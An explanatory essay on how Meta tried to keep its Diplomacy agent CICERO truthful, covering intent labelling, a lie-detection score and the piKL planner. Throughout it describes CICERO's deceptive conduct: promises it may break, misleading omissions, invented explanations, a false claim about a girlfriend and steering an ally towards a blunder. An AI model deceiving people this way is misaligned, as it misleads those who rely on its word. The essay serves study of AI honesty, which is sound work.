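# How Meta tried to keep CICERO's dialogue truthful, and where it fell short

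## What CICERO had to do and what Meta meant by honest

CICERO is an AI agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game of conquest and negotiation from 1959. Meta announced it on 22 November 2022 as the first AI to play the game at a human level. Diplomacy players negotiate in ordinary language before they move, so CICERO had to do the same. Human players often lie in these negotiations. Meta tried to build an agent that mostly would not, and its researchers described the result as honest, with qualifications that people sometimes dropped when quoting them later. Whether that description is right depends on what honesty requires, and the rules of the game complicate that question.

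### The rules that matter

In Diplomacy, seven players each run one of the powers of Europe in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centers, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the paper that Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues on Meta's team published in *Science* in 2022. A player can keep only one army or fleet for each center they own. Whoever gets 18 centers wins outright, but usually the players agree to stop or the game reaches a fixed end date, and a scoring rule divides the points. The games that tested CICERO ended after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centers, so twelve centers earned four times as much as six.

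Each game year has a spring turn and a fall turn for movement, then a winter turn in which players add or remove units. Before each movement turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs. Each player then writes one order for each of their units: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit, or (for a fleet) convoy an army across water. A player's full set of orders is their action for the turn. All seven players submit their orders at the same time.

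Players have to talk to each other to arrange support. Suppose an Italian army in Greece wants to take Bulgaria, where a Turkish army stands. One against one is a standoff, so neither army moves. If an Austrian army in neighbouring Serbia supports the attack, it is two against one and the Turkish army has to leave. Italy writes to Austria, and Austria agrees to help. But when the orders come in, Austria has told its army to hold, and the attack fails. The rules don't penalize Austria, because agreements made in conversation aren't binding. Meta warns in its introduction to the game that players can misrepresent their plans and double-deal. All Italy can do is trust Austria less next turn. In the league where CICERO played, the site hid usernames during games, which made it harder to carry a grudge from one game to the next.

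### One message, from plan to sending

CICERO has three main parts. A planner uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will do, and picks CICERO's own action. A dialogue model writes the messages. It is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Meta trained further on messages from 40,408 human games. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or are strategically poor. The planner gives the dialogue model an intent, which is a set of planned actions for CICERO and the player it is writing to. The dialogue model also receives the board and the chat. To teach the model how messages correspond to intents, Meta first had to label its human training messages with the moves they truthfully implied.

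Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with an exchange between CICERO, playing Austria, and Italy. CICERO has asked Italy for support into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. The planner first forecasts what human players would probably do after such a conversation, then adjusts the forecast towards moves with better expected results. This produces an intent: the army in Vienna moves to Bohemia, an Italian army in Tyrolia supports it, and, if the eventual message is faithful to the plan, CICERO's army in Serbia supports Italy's move from Greece into Bulgaria. The dialogue model turns the intent into several candidate messages, filters remove the bad ones, and CICERO sends Italy one of those left: "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL."

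"I have ordered" slightly overstates the facts. Serbia's support is only the current plan until the turn ends, because CICERO recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message and plays whichever intent it computed last.

### Sincere, kept, not misleading

Much of the argument about CICERO's honesty concerns that gap between a current plan and a final move. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), whose survey *AI Deception* treats CICERO as a leading example, write that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then upholds it. They define deception more broadly, as a regular pattern of causing false beliefs in others that serves some end other than telling the truth. This definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own.

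Three standards follow from this. A message is *sincere* if it matches the speaker's plan when the speaker sends it. A promise is *kept* if the speaker's later move matches it. A message is *not misleading* if neither what the speaker wrote nor what the speaker left out gives the recipient a false belief.

A player can meet one of these standards and fail another. Austria may plan to support the attack on Bulgaria when it writes to Italy, then break that sincere promise by ordering Serbia to hold after Turkey makes a better offer. Or Austria may promise support without intending to help, later find that helping suits it, and so keep an insincere promise. Or Austria may send the support as agreed and, in the same turn, move an army from Trieste into Venice, which Italy left empty because it took the agreement for an alliance. In this last case, Austria wrote nothing insincere and broke no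 promise, but Italy acted on a false belief that Austria had every reason not to correct.

Meta tried to make CICERO sincere by always giving its dialogue model the action that CICERO planned to play that turn. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also attributes CICERO's honesty to a dialogue model that always tries to communicate the actual plan.

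Even this was limited to the current turn, because the planner chose CICERO's action for that turn only. In a sample dialogue on Meta's project page, CICERO, again as Austria, recommends an attack on Turkey in the game's second turn. Italy is willing but says it will need help in 1902. "Of course, happy to do that!" CICERO replies. The intent behind such a message did include moves for the following turn, but they came from a model that imitates human players and the planner had not weighed them, so there was no settled plan for the promise to match.

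The design gave weaker support to keeping promises. The planner gave some weight to the conversation when it chose CICERO's final action, but a better move could outweigh it. One of the filters was meant to stop CICERO from revealing plans to players who could use them against it, which worked against the goal of not misleading people. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a critical essay also on LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Meta's team compared the game to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should honestly announce that they will play rock.

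The same essay questions whether sincerity of this kind is worth much. Someone who agrees to share a flat after secretly signing for another one is lying, while someone who agrees and then gets a dream job in another town a week later has changed plans. Meta's account of CICERO resembles the second case. But the essay argues that an intention needs some stability to count as one, and a plan that the system may replace after every message has very little. People also expect someone who changes plans to tell those who were relying on the old one. Sincerity alone does not require this, and an ally who isn't told goes on believing the original message. The objection is a good one, but even a weak standard matters, because an agent that could feed its dialogue model a decoy plan would have been able to lie at will.

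### What Meta claimed

Bakhtin and colleagues made their main claim near the end of the *Science* paper. They wrote that dishonesty is common in Diplomacy, but that they had still reached human-level play with an agent whose dialogue was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did not quantify "largely", and then conceded that CICERO occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans or got the state of the game wrong.

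Meta said less about honesty in its publicity. The research blog post, Meta's *CICERO* (2022), never uses the word "honest" and focuses on consistency between messages and intents, and between plans and past dialogue. It also includes a failure in which CICERO asks Italy to move to Venice and then contradicts its own request. The company's newsroom notice, Meta's *CICERO* (2022), makes no claim about honesty, although a video caption on the gameplay page attributes CICERO's strength to "its use of honesty".

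The best-known claim, that CICERO never intentionally backstabs, comes from a 2022 tweet by Mike Lewis, a Meta research scientist and one of the paper's authors. Park and colleagues quote him in their reference list as saying that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes the tweet's next words, "sometimes it changes its mind...". In the body of their survey, Park and colleagues shortened this to a claim that CICERO would never intentionally backstab its allies, which they then set out to refute. Lewis's claim was narrower. He described a design goal, explained it as sincerity about current plans, and admitted that CICERO might not keep its promises. Park and colleagues call one recorded case premeditated deception, and if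 they read it correctly, it contradicts even Lewis's narrower claim.

Other members of the team took the same position when they answered questions on Reddit on 8 December 2022 under the name MetaAI_Official. Noam Brown wrote that the dialogue model was trained to produce messages that honestly correspond to the intents, and that CICERO might "strategically withhold details of its plans" from a player it had chosen to attack. A colleague wrote that CICERO does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, wrote that it only "lied" by accident. A fourth answer made the more modest claim that CICERO checks its messages against its intended action and filters out "the most egregious cases" of mismatch.

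Brown had been blunter with the press. "Deception exists on a spectrum," he said, as quoted in *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* (Pradeep, 2022). He added that the team was filtering out the most extreme forms and that the bot would sometimes leave information out on purpose. Goff gave a more favorable account in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, saying that CICERO did not volunteer information without a reason but usually gave an honest answer to a specific question. Vice's own text called the agent "totally honest", which nobody on the team had claimed.

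### Why Meta wanted honesty

Meta's reasons were practical. One was to control the language model, which would have picked up human habits if left to imitate human messages. Goff told Vice that the model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data". A model that is given a plan to put into words also has to infer much less about which moves are legal or sensible.

CICERO also had to coordinate with other players. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, many of them about exact joint moves, and a joint attack fails if the two sides have different moves in mind. It also had to keep other players' trust, because a player who catches an ally lying, or even just confused, can support someone else instead. A member of the team wrote on Reddit that the best human players lie very rarely for this reason.

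The team acknowledged that honesty also had drawbacks, since it is dangerous to tell a neighbour that you plan to invade them. Human players who are about to attack seldom say so, so the dialogue model had few examples of how to talk honestly in that position, and its messages there could go wrong. Goff thought the danger was overrated. He told Vice that as CICERO became more truthful, it revealed more of its attacks to their targets but performed better anyway. Bakhtin and colleagues treated such leaks as a risk and built a filter against them.

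### The league result

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. An even split among seven players would give each about 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more.

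CICERO's opponents mostly assumed it was human, according to *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a *Science* news report reposted by the University of Southern California's ICT. The site where they played told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but Meta did not announce which games included CICERO. Meta wanted to see whether the agent could pass for a person, and it expected players to treat a known bot differently. It told the players after the research ended.

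It is uncertain how much CICERO's dialogue contributed to its score. Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist at the same university who studies negotiation agents, said in the news report that he suspected the planning might have contributed more. Emily Dinan of the CICERO team wrote on Reddit that they had not tested a version without intents, or one that did not talk, against human players. She said players would have found either version frustrating and soon recognised it as a machine. The league score therefore cannot by itself confirm Goff's view that CICERO does better when it does not lie.

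## Labelling human messages with truthful intents

A language model trained to imitate Diplomacy players will also learn to write their lies. Meta trained CICERO's dialogue model on almost 12.9 million messages from human games. Training raised the probability the model gave to the words each player wrote, whether the player was sincere or lying.

The model also had to follow an intent, so it learned p(y | x, z), the probability of a message y given the situation x and the intent z. This required each human message to be labelled with the moves it was about. Meta's records held only the players' messages and submitted orders, so Meta had to infer the intents. Bakhtin and colleagues defined the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that the sender and recipient would take, on this turn and the next few, if the conversation stopped there.

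### Why the players' real moves make poor labels

The simplest label for a message, the orders that the two players went on to submit, fails when the sender was lying. Suppose England promises France that it will stay out of Belgium, and then invades. The training example would pair a plan to invade Belgium with a promise not to. From enough examples like this, the dialogue model would learn to write such promises when England plans to invade, and CICERO would lie even though its planner had supplied the true plan.

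It also fails when the sender was honest but changed plans later in the turn. The label then has little to do with the message, and a model trained on many such pairs learns to give intents less weight. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they wanted labels to match each message's content closely, because a closer match gives finer control over what the model writes.

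An earlier experiment gives some idea of how often players lie. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reported on twelve games in which players had to mark each message as truthful or as a lie before a chat bot would pass it on. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. The study defined a lie as saying something you know to be false in order to deceive the listener. Players marked about 5% of their 17,289 messages as lies.

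At the same rate, Meta's data would contain more than 600,000 lies, but that rate may not apply. Peskov and colleagues recruited top-ranked players as well as beginners and offered a $10 bonus for telling the most successful lies. They also asked players to mark a message as a lie if it mixed truth with falsehood.

### Finding lies through likely complaints

Nobody had marked the lies in Meta's games, so the team looked for them indirectly. A player who finds out about a lie will often complain about it on the next turn. A dialogue model can estimate how probable any given message is, so Meta could estimate how likely a complaint was after each turn, whether or not anyone really complained. The result is the lie score:

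L(sₜ, Dₜ) = max over i, j of Σ P(i sends m to j | sₜ₊₁, Dₜ), summed over all m in M

Here sₜ is the state of the game on turn t, and Dₜ is that turn's dialogue. M is a set of messages Meta chose in advance, including phrases like "you lied to me last turn". P is the probability that player i would send one of these messages to player j at the start of the next turn, given what they wrote on turn t and the outcome of the orders. The lie score is the highest sum of these probabilities for any pair of players, so a single likely accusation is enough to make a turn look dishonest.

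If Austria has promised to support Italy's attack on Bulgaria but orders its army to hold, Italy is much more likely to open the next turn with an accusation than if the support had arrived. This raises that turn's lie score, even if the real Italian player kept quiet.

Brown and colleagues calculated these probabilities with a dialogue model they had trained without intents, since the intents did not exist yet. They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores from the intent model's training data. Because they removed a fixed share, the score only had to rank the turns roughly correctly, not give the true probability of a lie. Bakhtin and colleagues call the method a "zero-shot" lie detector because it needed no training on examples of lies.

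Judging a turn in hindsight is easier than judging a message as it arrives. In the two games that Peskov and colleagues kept for testing, players had marked 207 messages as lies. The recipients caught 42 of these and the researchers' best model caught 38, while neither caught 137. The recipients and the model had to decide before the orders came in, whereas the lie score uses the position afterwards, when many broken promises are obvious.

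Meta used the lie score only to prepare training data. A member of the team, writing on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said the final agent does not explicitly try to detect deception by other players, although it may do so implicitly when it predicts their moves.

### From a message to its label

Meta trained the intent model on the remaining turns, which it called the "truthful" subset. It started with BART-large, a general language model that it had already trained to write Diplomacy messages. Meta then trained the model to predict the orders a player submitted at the end of the turn, given the board, the earlier orders and the conversation. Players in the truthful subset mostly did what they had written, so the model learned to predict that they would.

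To label a message, Meta gave the intent model the conversation only up to and including that message, so that later changes of plan would not affect the prediction. Meta then added two invented messages, one from each player to the other, both reading "I've entered those orders." These led the model to predict what the players would do if they had just agreed on the content of the message, even if the recipient later refused.

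Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an exchange between England, which has a fleet in the North Sea, and France, which has a unit in Belgium. England asks whether France would like the fleet to support the unit in Belgium. France declines because the unit is moving to Holland, and England replies that it will support the move. At the end of the turn, France orders the unit to Holland and England orders its fleet to support it, as agreed.

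For England's opening question, the intent model received only the question and the invented agreement. It predicted that the French unit would hold in Belgium with the English fleet's support, as the question implies. Using those final orders as the label would have paired an offer to protect Belgium with an attack on Holland, which France had not yet mentioned. England's later reply, "Alright, I'll support you in", got a different label because France had mentioned Holland by then. The dialogue model learned to write this reply from an input containing the two earlier messages, along with the French move to Holland and the English support for it.

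The procedure can also give a lie a truthful label. Suppose England had sent the same reply and then ordered its fleet somewhere else. The intent model labels the message using only the conversation, not England's real orders, so it will probably predict the support that England promised. The lie stays in the dialogue model's training data, but as an example of what to write when you do plan to help. This works even for lies that the lie score missed, as long as most of the players in the intent model's training data meant what they wrote.

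The labels for senders have a weakness, however. When predicting the recipient's orders, the intent model received only the messages between the two players, but when predicting the sender's, it received the sender's messages with every player. Suppose England promises France its support and, on the same turn, tells Germany that it is about to betray France. The invented agreement with France should push the prediction towards support, but the message to Germany could push it back towards betrayal. Meta would then have labelled a friendly message with a hostile plan, which would teach the dialogue model to write deceptive messages, the behaviour Meta was trying to prevent.

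### How accurate the labels were

Brown and colleagues tested the intent model on 194 messages they labelled by hand. For example, the correct label for "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" is an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. A prediction counted as correct if it contained the orders in the label. The team started with a basic model and added one improvement at a time.

| Version of the intent model | Correct predictions |
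|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| + first trained to write Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| + invented messages of agreement | 93% |
| + trained only on the truthful subset | 97% |

Removing the dishonest turns made the smallest difference, at four percentage points, or about eight of the 194 messages. It still cut the remaining errors by more than half, from about 14 to about 6. The team added this step last, and it might have made a bigger difference to a weaker model.

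The sample was also small. By a standard calculation, a result of 97% on 194 messages is compatible with a true accuracy of about 93% to 99%. The people who built the system also wrote the correct answers, and they could only test messages that mention definite orders. Much of the talk in Diplomacy is vaguer. It is hard to say, for example, which orders would be the right label for a general offer of friendship.

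There is separate evidence that the dialogue model used the labels. Adding intents to its input reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.94 to 7.70 on messages it had not trained on. But this doesn't show that the labels were truthful, because the players' real moves would also have helped the model predict their messages, including lies.

None of these figures measure how many lies the lie score caught or how many honest turns it wrongly removed. Meta could have tested the score on games collected by Peskov and colleagues, in which players had marked their own lies. The supplement cites that dataset as prior work but reports no such test.

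### Which model got the cleaned data

Meta removed 5% of turns from the training data for the intent model only, although the supplement says they were removed "from the dataset". Brown and colleagues set aside 20,563 messages for validation and trained the dialogue model on the rest, about 12.88 million, without excluding the dishonest ones. They used the finished intent model to label every message in the training data. In their diagram of the process, Bakhtin and colleagues likewise mention the truthful subset only for the intent model, and describe the dialogue model as learning to predict "each dataset message" from its label.

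Park and colleagues blur this distinction when they write that Meta trained CICERO "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset". The original paper uses that phrase only for the intent model, which wrote no messages and played no part in live games. The phrase doesn't fit the dialogue model, which wrote everything CICERO sent.

CICERO's dialogue model probably learned from hundreds of thousands of lies told by human players, which helps explain its false statements. Meta relied on the intent labels to turn those lies into examples of honest writing, but this could only work for lies about the moves in the label.

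### Lies that the method could not catch

The lie score identifies turns that are likely to lead to an accusation, which are not quite the same as turns that contain lies. A player who honestly changed plans at the last minute may face the same complaint as one who never meant to help. This hardly matters for training the intent model, because in both cases the orders don't match the conversation, so the turn is a bad example of players doing what they wrote.

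Missed lies are a bigger concern. If the victim never discovers the lie, there will be no complaint to predict. For example, England might falsely tell France that Germany is planning to attack Burgundy. If the attack doesn't come, France may conclude that Germany changed its mind or that the warning scared Germany off. France then has little reason to accuse England, so the lie score stays low.

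Removing 5% of turns also removes far fewer lies than one might expect. Peskov's players marked 5% of messages as lies, and a single turn contains many messages. One of their games lasted ten game years, or twenty rounds of negotiation. If all twelve games had lasted that long, the average round would have contained three or four lies. Meta's cut could remove only the turns where an accusation seemed most likely, so many turns with some lying must have stayed in.

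Many of those lies were not about the orders of the two players talking. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 842 messages that players in the 2020 games had marked as lies. Only 286 of them, about a third, were about moves. Others were false excuses, pretended loyalty or attempts to withhold information, and more than half fell into a mixed group labelled "other". The division is rough because the researchers sorted the messages by keyword. Their own lie detector, which evaluates proposed moves, missed 61 of the 80 lies in its test, and 41 of those 61 contained no proposal that it could evaluate.

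Meta's labels have a similar limitation. An intent lists only orders for the sender and the recipient. Bakhtin and colleagues considered including third parties' actions or a message's tone, but decided against it. Richer intents would have been harder to infer from human messages and harder for the planner to choose, and they might have given the dialogue model inputs unlike its training data. So when England lies to France about Germany's plans, the label contains only English and French orders, which can still be accurate. The label can also be accurate when a player falsely blames a late reply on a bad day at work. In both cases, the dialogue model learns to write a false statement alongside a truthful plan, and giving it CICERO's real plan during a game does nothing to stop it from writing similar statements.

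## Choosing what to say from the planned move

The labelled messages taught the dialogue model to turn an intent into words. During a game there was no human message to label, so CICERO had to construct an intent before writing a message.

In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays England and asks France for a "bounce", a deliberate standoff, in the English Channel. France refuses because its fleet in Brest has to go to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. CICERO then forms a new intent, in which the English fleet in London goes to the North Sea and the French fleet goes where France said it would. The dialogue model uses this intent to write, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." The message is sincere if the English order in the intent is CICERO's real plan. The rest of an intent is less closely tied to what CICERO plans or predicts.

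### How CICERO built an intent

CICERO based what it said about its own orders for the current turn on the action it planned to submit. Brown and colleagues had the planner choose a single action, rather than a range of possible ones, to keep CICERO's words consistent with its moves.

CICERO couldn't decide the recipient's orders, only propose them. The planner estimated how likely the recipient was to take each action, and how well CICERO would do if they took it. A separate model, the imitation intent model, estimated which actions a human player would be likely to bring up at that point in the conversation. Meta had trained it on the labelled human messages to predict the intent of the next message. CICERO considered an action only if both estimates gave it at least a tenth of the probability of the likeliest action:

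π(a) ≥ 0.1 × max π(a′)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and the maximum is over all actions a′ the recipient might take. Among the actions that passed both tests, CICERO chose the one with the highest expected value for itself. If none passed, it used the imitation model's top choice.

Suppose CICERO is playing Austria and writing to Italy, which has an army in Tyrolia (the numbers here are invented). The planner gives a 40% chance that the army holds, 10% that it supports Austria into Bohemia and 6% that it attacks Munich. All three are above the planner's limit of 4%. The imitation model gives them 50%, 20% and 1%, so its limit is 5%. This rules out the attack on Munich, even if Austria would like it best. If Austria gains more from the support than from the hold, CICERO asks for support, although the planner's figures make a hold four times as likely.

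The planner gave a high probability to moves that people tend to make after such a conversation and to moves that would be good for the recipient, so CICERO could suggest something better than the recipient had in mind. But the rule for choosing a proposal did not require it to be good for the recipient. If CICERO was playing Austria and Italy was likely to leave Venice empty anyway, CICERO could encourage that blunder because it suited Austria best. Meta's description of the dialogue as "helpful" was true only when the two players' interests matched well enough.

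For later turns, CICERO used only the imitation model. Given the orders already chosen for the current turn, the model generated a likely continuation for both players through the end of the next movement turn. Brown and colleagues thought careful planning mattered less for these turns because the future board was so uncertain, and skipping it saved time.

Time pressure also affected messages about the current turn, which did not always match CICERO's latest plan when they were sent. CICERO needed 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message, and turns lasted five minutes. Meta ran each conversation on a separate machine and used another machine to update CICERO's orders. A new message from France interrupted only the machine that was writing to France, so CICERO could send England a message based on a plan that was slightly out of date. CICERO also reused an intent for several messages in a row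 if nobody had written to it in between.

### Three plans for England

Bakhtin and colleagues gave the dialogue model three different intents for the same position to show how much the intent mattered. In that position, CICERO plays England and has an army in Edinburgh, which it can convoy across the North Sea.

| England's plan | To France | To Germany | To Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy the army to Belgium with French and German support, and take Norway without threatening Russia | Asks for support into Belgium | Asks for support into Belgium and predicts that France will fall | Mentions a chance at Belgium and asks for help into Denmark next year |
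| Convoy the army to Norway and move to the Barents Sea against Russia | Asks what the plan is for Belgium | Announces both moves | Asks whether an army in Norway would be a problem |
| Convoy the army to Norway and support France into Belgium to keep Germany out | Offers support into Belgium, and otherwise threatens Holland | Says that Germany seems set for three new units, and asks whether it will block Russia | Asks whether an army in Norway would be a problem |

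The messages follow the plans. England asks for help moving into Belgium only when it intends to go there, and offers France support only when it intends to give it.

Under the second plan, England is about to attack Russia and tells Germany about the move to the Barents Sea, but it sends Russia exactly the same message as under the third plan, which includes no such attack. The message is sincere, because England does intend to put an army in Norway. However, Russia could easily conclude that this is the only English move it has to worry about.

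Germany has a similar problem under the third plan. England tells it, "Looks like you'll get three builds unless France bounces you!" A build is a new unit for a captured center. The message doesn't contradict England's orders, but if Germany is counting on Belgium for one of the three, England is encouraging that hope while planning to help France keep Germany out.

### How often the messages fitted the plan

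Bakhtin and colleagues also had two expert Diplomacy players rate messages that three versions of the dialogue model wrote for 126 situations from human games. The simplest version received only the conversation, the next also received the state of the game, and the full version received an intent as well. The experts judged whether each message was consistent with the board, whether it was consistent with the agent's plan, and whether it was notably good by the standard of an average human player.

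| What the model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| + game state | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| + intent | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

In ratings of unfiltered messages, adding the intent cut the number that did not fit the plan from 21 to 9 out of 126. It made less difference to mistakes about the board, where most of the improvement came from giving the model the state of the game.

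Both raters had co-written the paper. They knew that a model had written every message but not which version, so they could not easily favor the full one. They could still have been too lenient or too strict with all three. They had also picked the situations themselves, choosing interesting ones, so the error rate in ordinary play may have been different.

The first version's messages fit the plan 76% of the time, which is surprisingly high for a model that had no access to it. One explanation is that a message can fit a plan by saying very little about it, as with "What's the plan for Bel?", which is compatible with almost anything England might do. The full version's 93% therefore means that its messages seldom contradicted the plan, but they may not have usually revealed it.

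Andrew Goff put the case for CICERO's sincerity more strongly on Reddit, where he answered questions as MetaAI_Official and wrote that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them". The ratings support this as a general description, but the exceptions were frequent enough that Meta needed a filter. In its announcement, Meta said that robustly aligning language models with specific intentions was an open problem.

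There is no comparable evidence that intents helped CICERO win. In simulated games against six bots that imitated human players, Brown and colleagues found that CICERO did as well or better without intents. They explained that these bots responded to the number of friendly messages, whatever the content, and that CICERO could send more messages without intents. Human players would probably have cared more about what the messages said.

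Some critics doubt that CICERO's words were connected to its intents. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a forum comment about the phrase "I will keep Gal a DMZ", a promise to keep units out of Galicia. The commenter suggested that this might not be a commitment, just something winning players tend to say in that position. The England example is good evidence against this for current orders, because the messages changed with the intent while the board stayed the same. The objection is stronger for a demilitarized zone, which is supposed to last many turns, because the intent ended with the next movement turn. Meta also set the dialogue model to imitate players in roughly the top fifth by rating, so copying what strong players say was part of the design.

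### What a list of orders leaves out

Much of what people say in Diplomacy isn't about a particular order. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, had annotators record the game actions in 8,878 utterances by human players. About half, 4,412, expressed no intended move, such as "Lemme think about your idea". Only 598 gave full information. Most of the others left something out, such as the unit's type or location, and in some the player agreed to something without saying what it was.

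Even a message about an order can contain more than the intent does. In a training example that Brown and colleagues made up to show the format, Turkey asks Austria for support into the Ionian Sea and adds that it can't have Italy in the Aegean. The intent includes the Turkish fleet's move and the Austrian support, but not Turkey's reason for the move.

CICERO had the same problem when it gave reasons. The planner chose actions by comparing numbers, so it produced no verbal explanation for the dialogue model to pass on. The dialogue model had to make up a plausible one, and Brown and colleagues found that it was bad at explaining complicated sets of moves. Park and colleagues quote an exchange in which CICERO told the player controlling Russia why it had attacked. The intent could not ensure that this explanation was true.

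*Alliances and later turns* are another gap. In one of Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human Italy. Italy replied "Of course!" and deceptively offered to work together against Austria. The researchers' method for detecting broken commitments missed the deception because Italy had promised no specific order. CICERO could make an equally vague promise, and almost any intent would be consistent with it.

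Meta was partly responsible for CICERO's expressions of feeling. To improve CICERO's opening message in each game, the team inserted two messages by Diplomacy experts into the conversation history, as if CICERO had already sent them to other players. In one, Austria tells Germany, "I always like to see Germany doing well as Austria". Human judges preferred the resulting messages in 73% of 121 comparisons. Brown and colleagues wrote that intents still controlled the substance of CICERO's messages, but intents don't represent feelings about other players.

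CICERO's claims about third parties could have had a better basis if the dialogue model had had access to the planner's predictions about them. The planner predicted what all seven players would do, but the intent included only the orders of CICERO and the recipient. If CICERO warned France about a German attack, the warning could therefore contradict what the planner expected Germany to do.

The dialogue model did have information about *past events*, because its input included the orders from recent turns. It still sometimes described moves that had never happened, and it often miscounted armies or territories by one or two. It had no true information about *its own circumstances*. Human players chat about their personal lives, earlier games and problems with the website, and the model learned to do the same. One example, included in Park and colleagues' survey, is CICERO's claim to be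 on the phone with its girlfriend.

### Hostile plans

The imitation model kept the orders proposed for the recipient close to what people usually talk about, but nothing similar constrained CICERO's own orders. If the planner chose to attack Russia, the dialogue model had to write to Russia with that attack in its input, and its training data contained few examples of this.

Players seldom tell a victim that they plan to attack. Meta's labelling made hostile intents even rarer in the training data, because a reassuring message usually got a peaceful label even if the sender then attacked. This avoided pairing such lies with hostile plans, but it also gave the model less practice at writing messages based on a hostile plan.

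Some of the remaining hostile examples may have been friendly messages mislabeled as hostile, which would have taught the model to hide an attack. The model could also make the opposite mistake of revealing an attack, which Meta tried to prevent with the value filter.

### Why Meta kept intents simple

Meta left tone and third parties out of its intents because they would have been hard to label, hard to plan and possibly unfamiliar to the dialogue model. For the same reasons, it rejected intents that specify which orders to discuss. The labelling problem is clearest with tone, since the game records contain every player's orders but not the tone a player intended. The planner would also have had to work out how a warmer tone or a remark about Germany affects the final score.

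As a result, CICERO's planner could not select which parts of a plan to reveal. It passed all of CICERO's orders to the dialogue model, which determined what to mention. When England asked Russia about Norway and left out the Barents Sea, the omission came from the language model's learned patterns, not from a strategic decision. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that their intents gave CICERO limited control over revealing information, asking questions and explaining its actions.

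Richer intents would not necessarily have made CICERO more truthful, though. The planner had to pass on CICERO's real move. If it had been free to choose claims about Germany by expected value, it would have picked whichever claim worked best on the recipient, true or not. Meta would have needed another rule to make those claims match the planner's forecast of what Germany would do.

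## Why a sincere promise did not bind the next move

The planner gave the dialogue model the action that CICERO really planned to play, but the planner could choose a different action after the next message. CICERO kept no list of its promises. A promise to Italy was just a line in the chat, and it affected CICERO's orders only through the planner's calculations. In effect, those calculations attached only a small penalty to breaking the promise.

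### What the planner weighed

The anchor policy predicts what a player will do, given the board and the conversation. Meta trained a language model on human games to make this prediction. The model reads the position, the recent orders and the messages that one player has sent and received, then writes out the orders that each player would submit. It assigns a probability to every action. If Austria has told Italy that it will support the attack on Bulgaria, actions that include the support become more likely, because people who make such promises usually keep them.

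Some people break their promises, and the anchor policy reflects that because its purpose was to predict what people would do. Meta removed the most dishonest turns from the intent model's training data, but Brown and colleagues mention no such step for the anchor policy.

The planner also needed the expected value of each action. A separate network, the value function, estimated each player's expected final score from a position, where 1.0 is the whole score and 1/7 (about 0.143) is average. To value an action, the planner combined it with the other six players' predicted actions, worked out the resulting board, and took the value function's estimate of CICERO's score from there.

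An agent that used only the anchor policy would be easy to fool. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a model that imitates human players gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Then Russia wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium. In human games, players usually write such thanks only after a real agreement, so the model had learned that the thanks predict the move.

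An agent that only maximized its score would not learn the conventions that human allies expect. Bakhtin and colleagues report that, for this reason, an algorithm trained purely by playing against itself did badly with several human players, even in games without dialogue.

The planning algorithm, piKL, combines the two. It assumes that each player is looking for a policy π, a set of probabilities for their possible actions, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

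U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the player's expected value, given what the others are likely to do, and τ is the anchor policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the player's probabilities match the anchor policy's, and it grows as the player favors actions that are unlikely under the anchor policy. λ sets the size of the penalty for this difference. When λ is large, the player stays close to the anchor policy, as *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains. When λ is close to zero, the player simply tries to maximize expected value.

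Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL works in rounds. In each round it gives every action a weight of

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the average value of action a against the others' policies so far. It then blends the result into a running prediction and repeats. If one action is worth 0.01 more than another and λ is 0.1, its odds rise by about 10% compared with the human forecast. If λ is 0.001, the same small advantage multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

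*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) compared these two settings in Diplomacy without dialogue. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. With λ at 0.001, it was more human-like than planning methods without an anchor policy and at least as strong.

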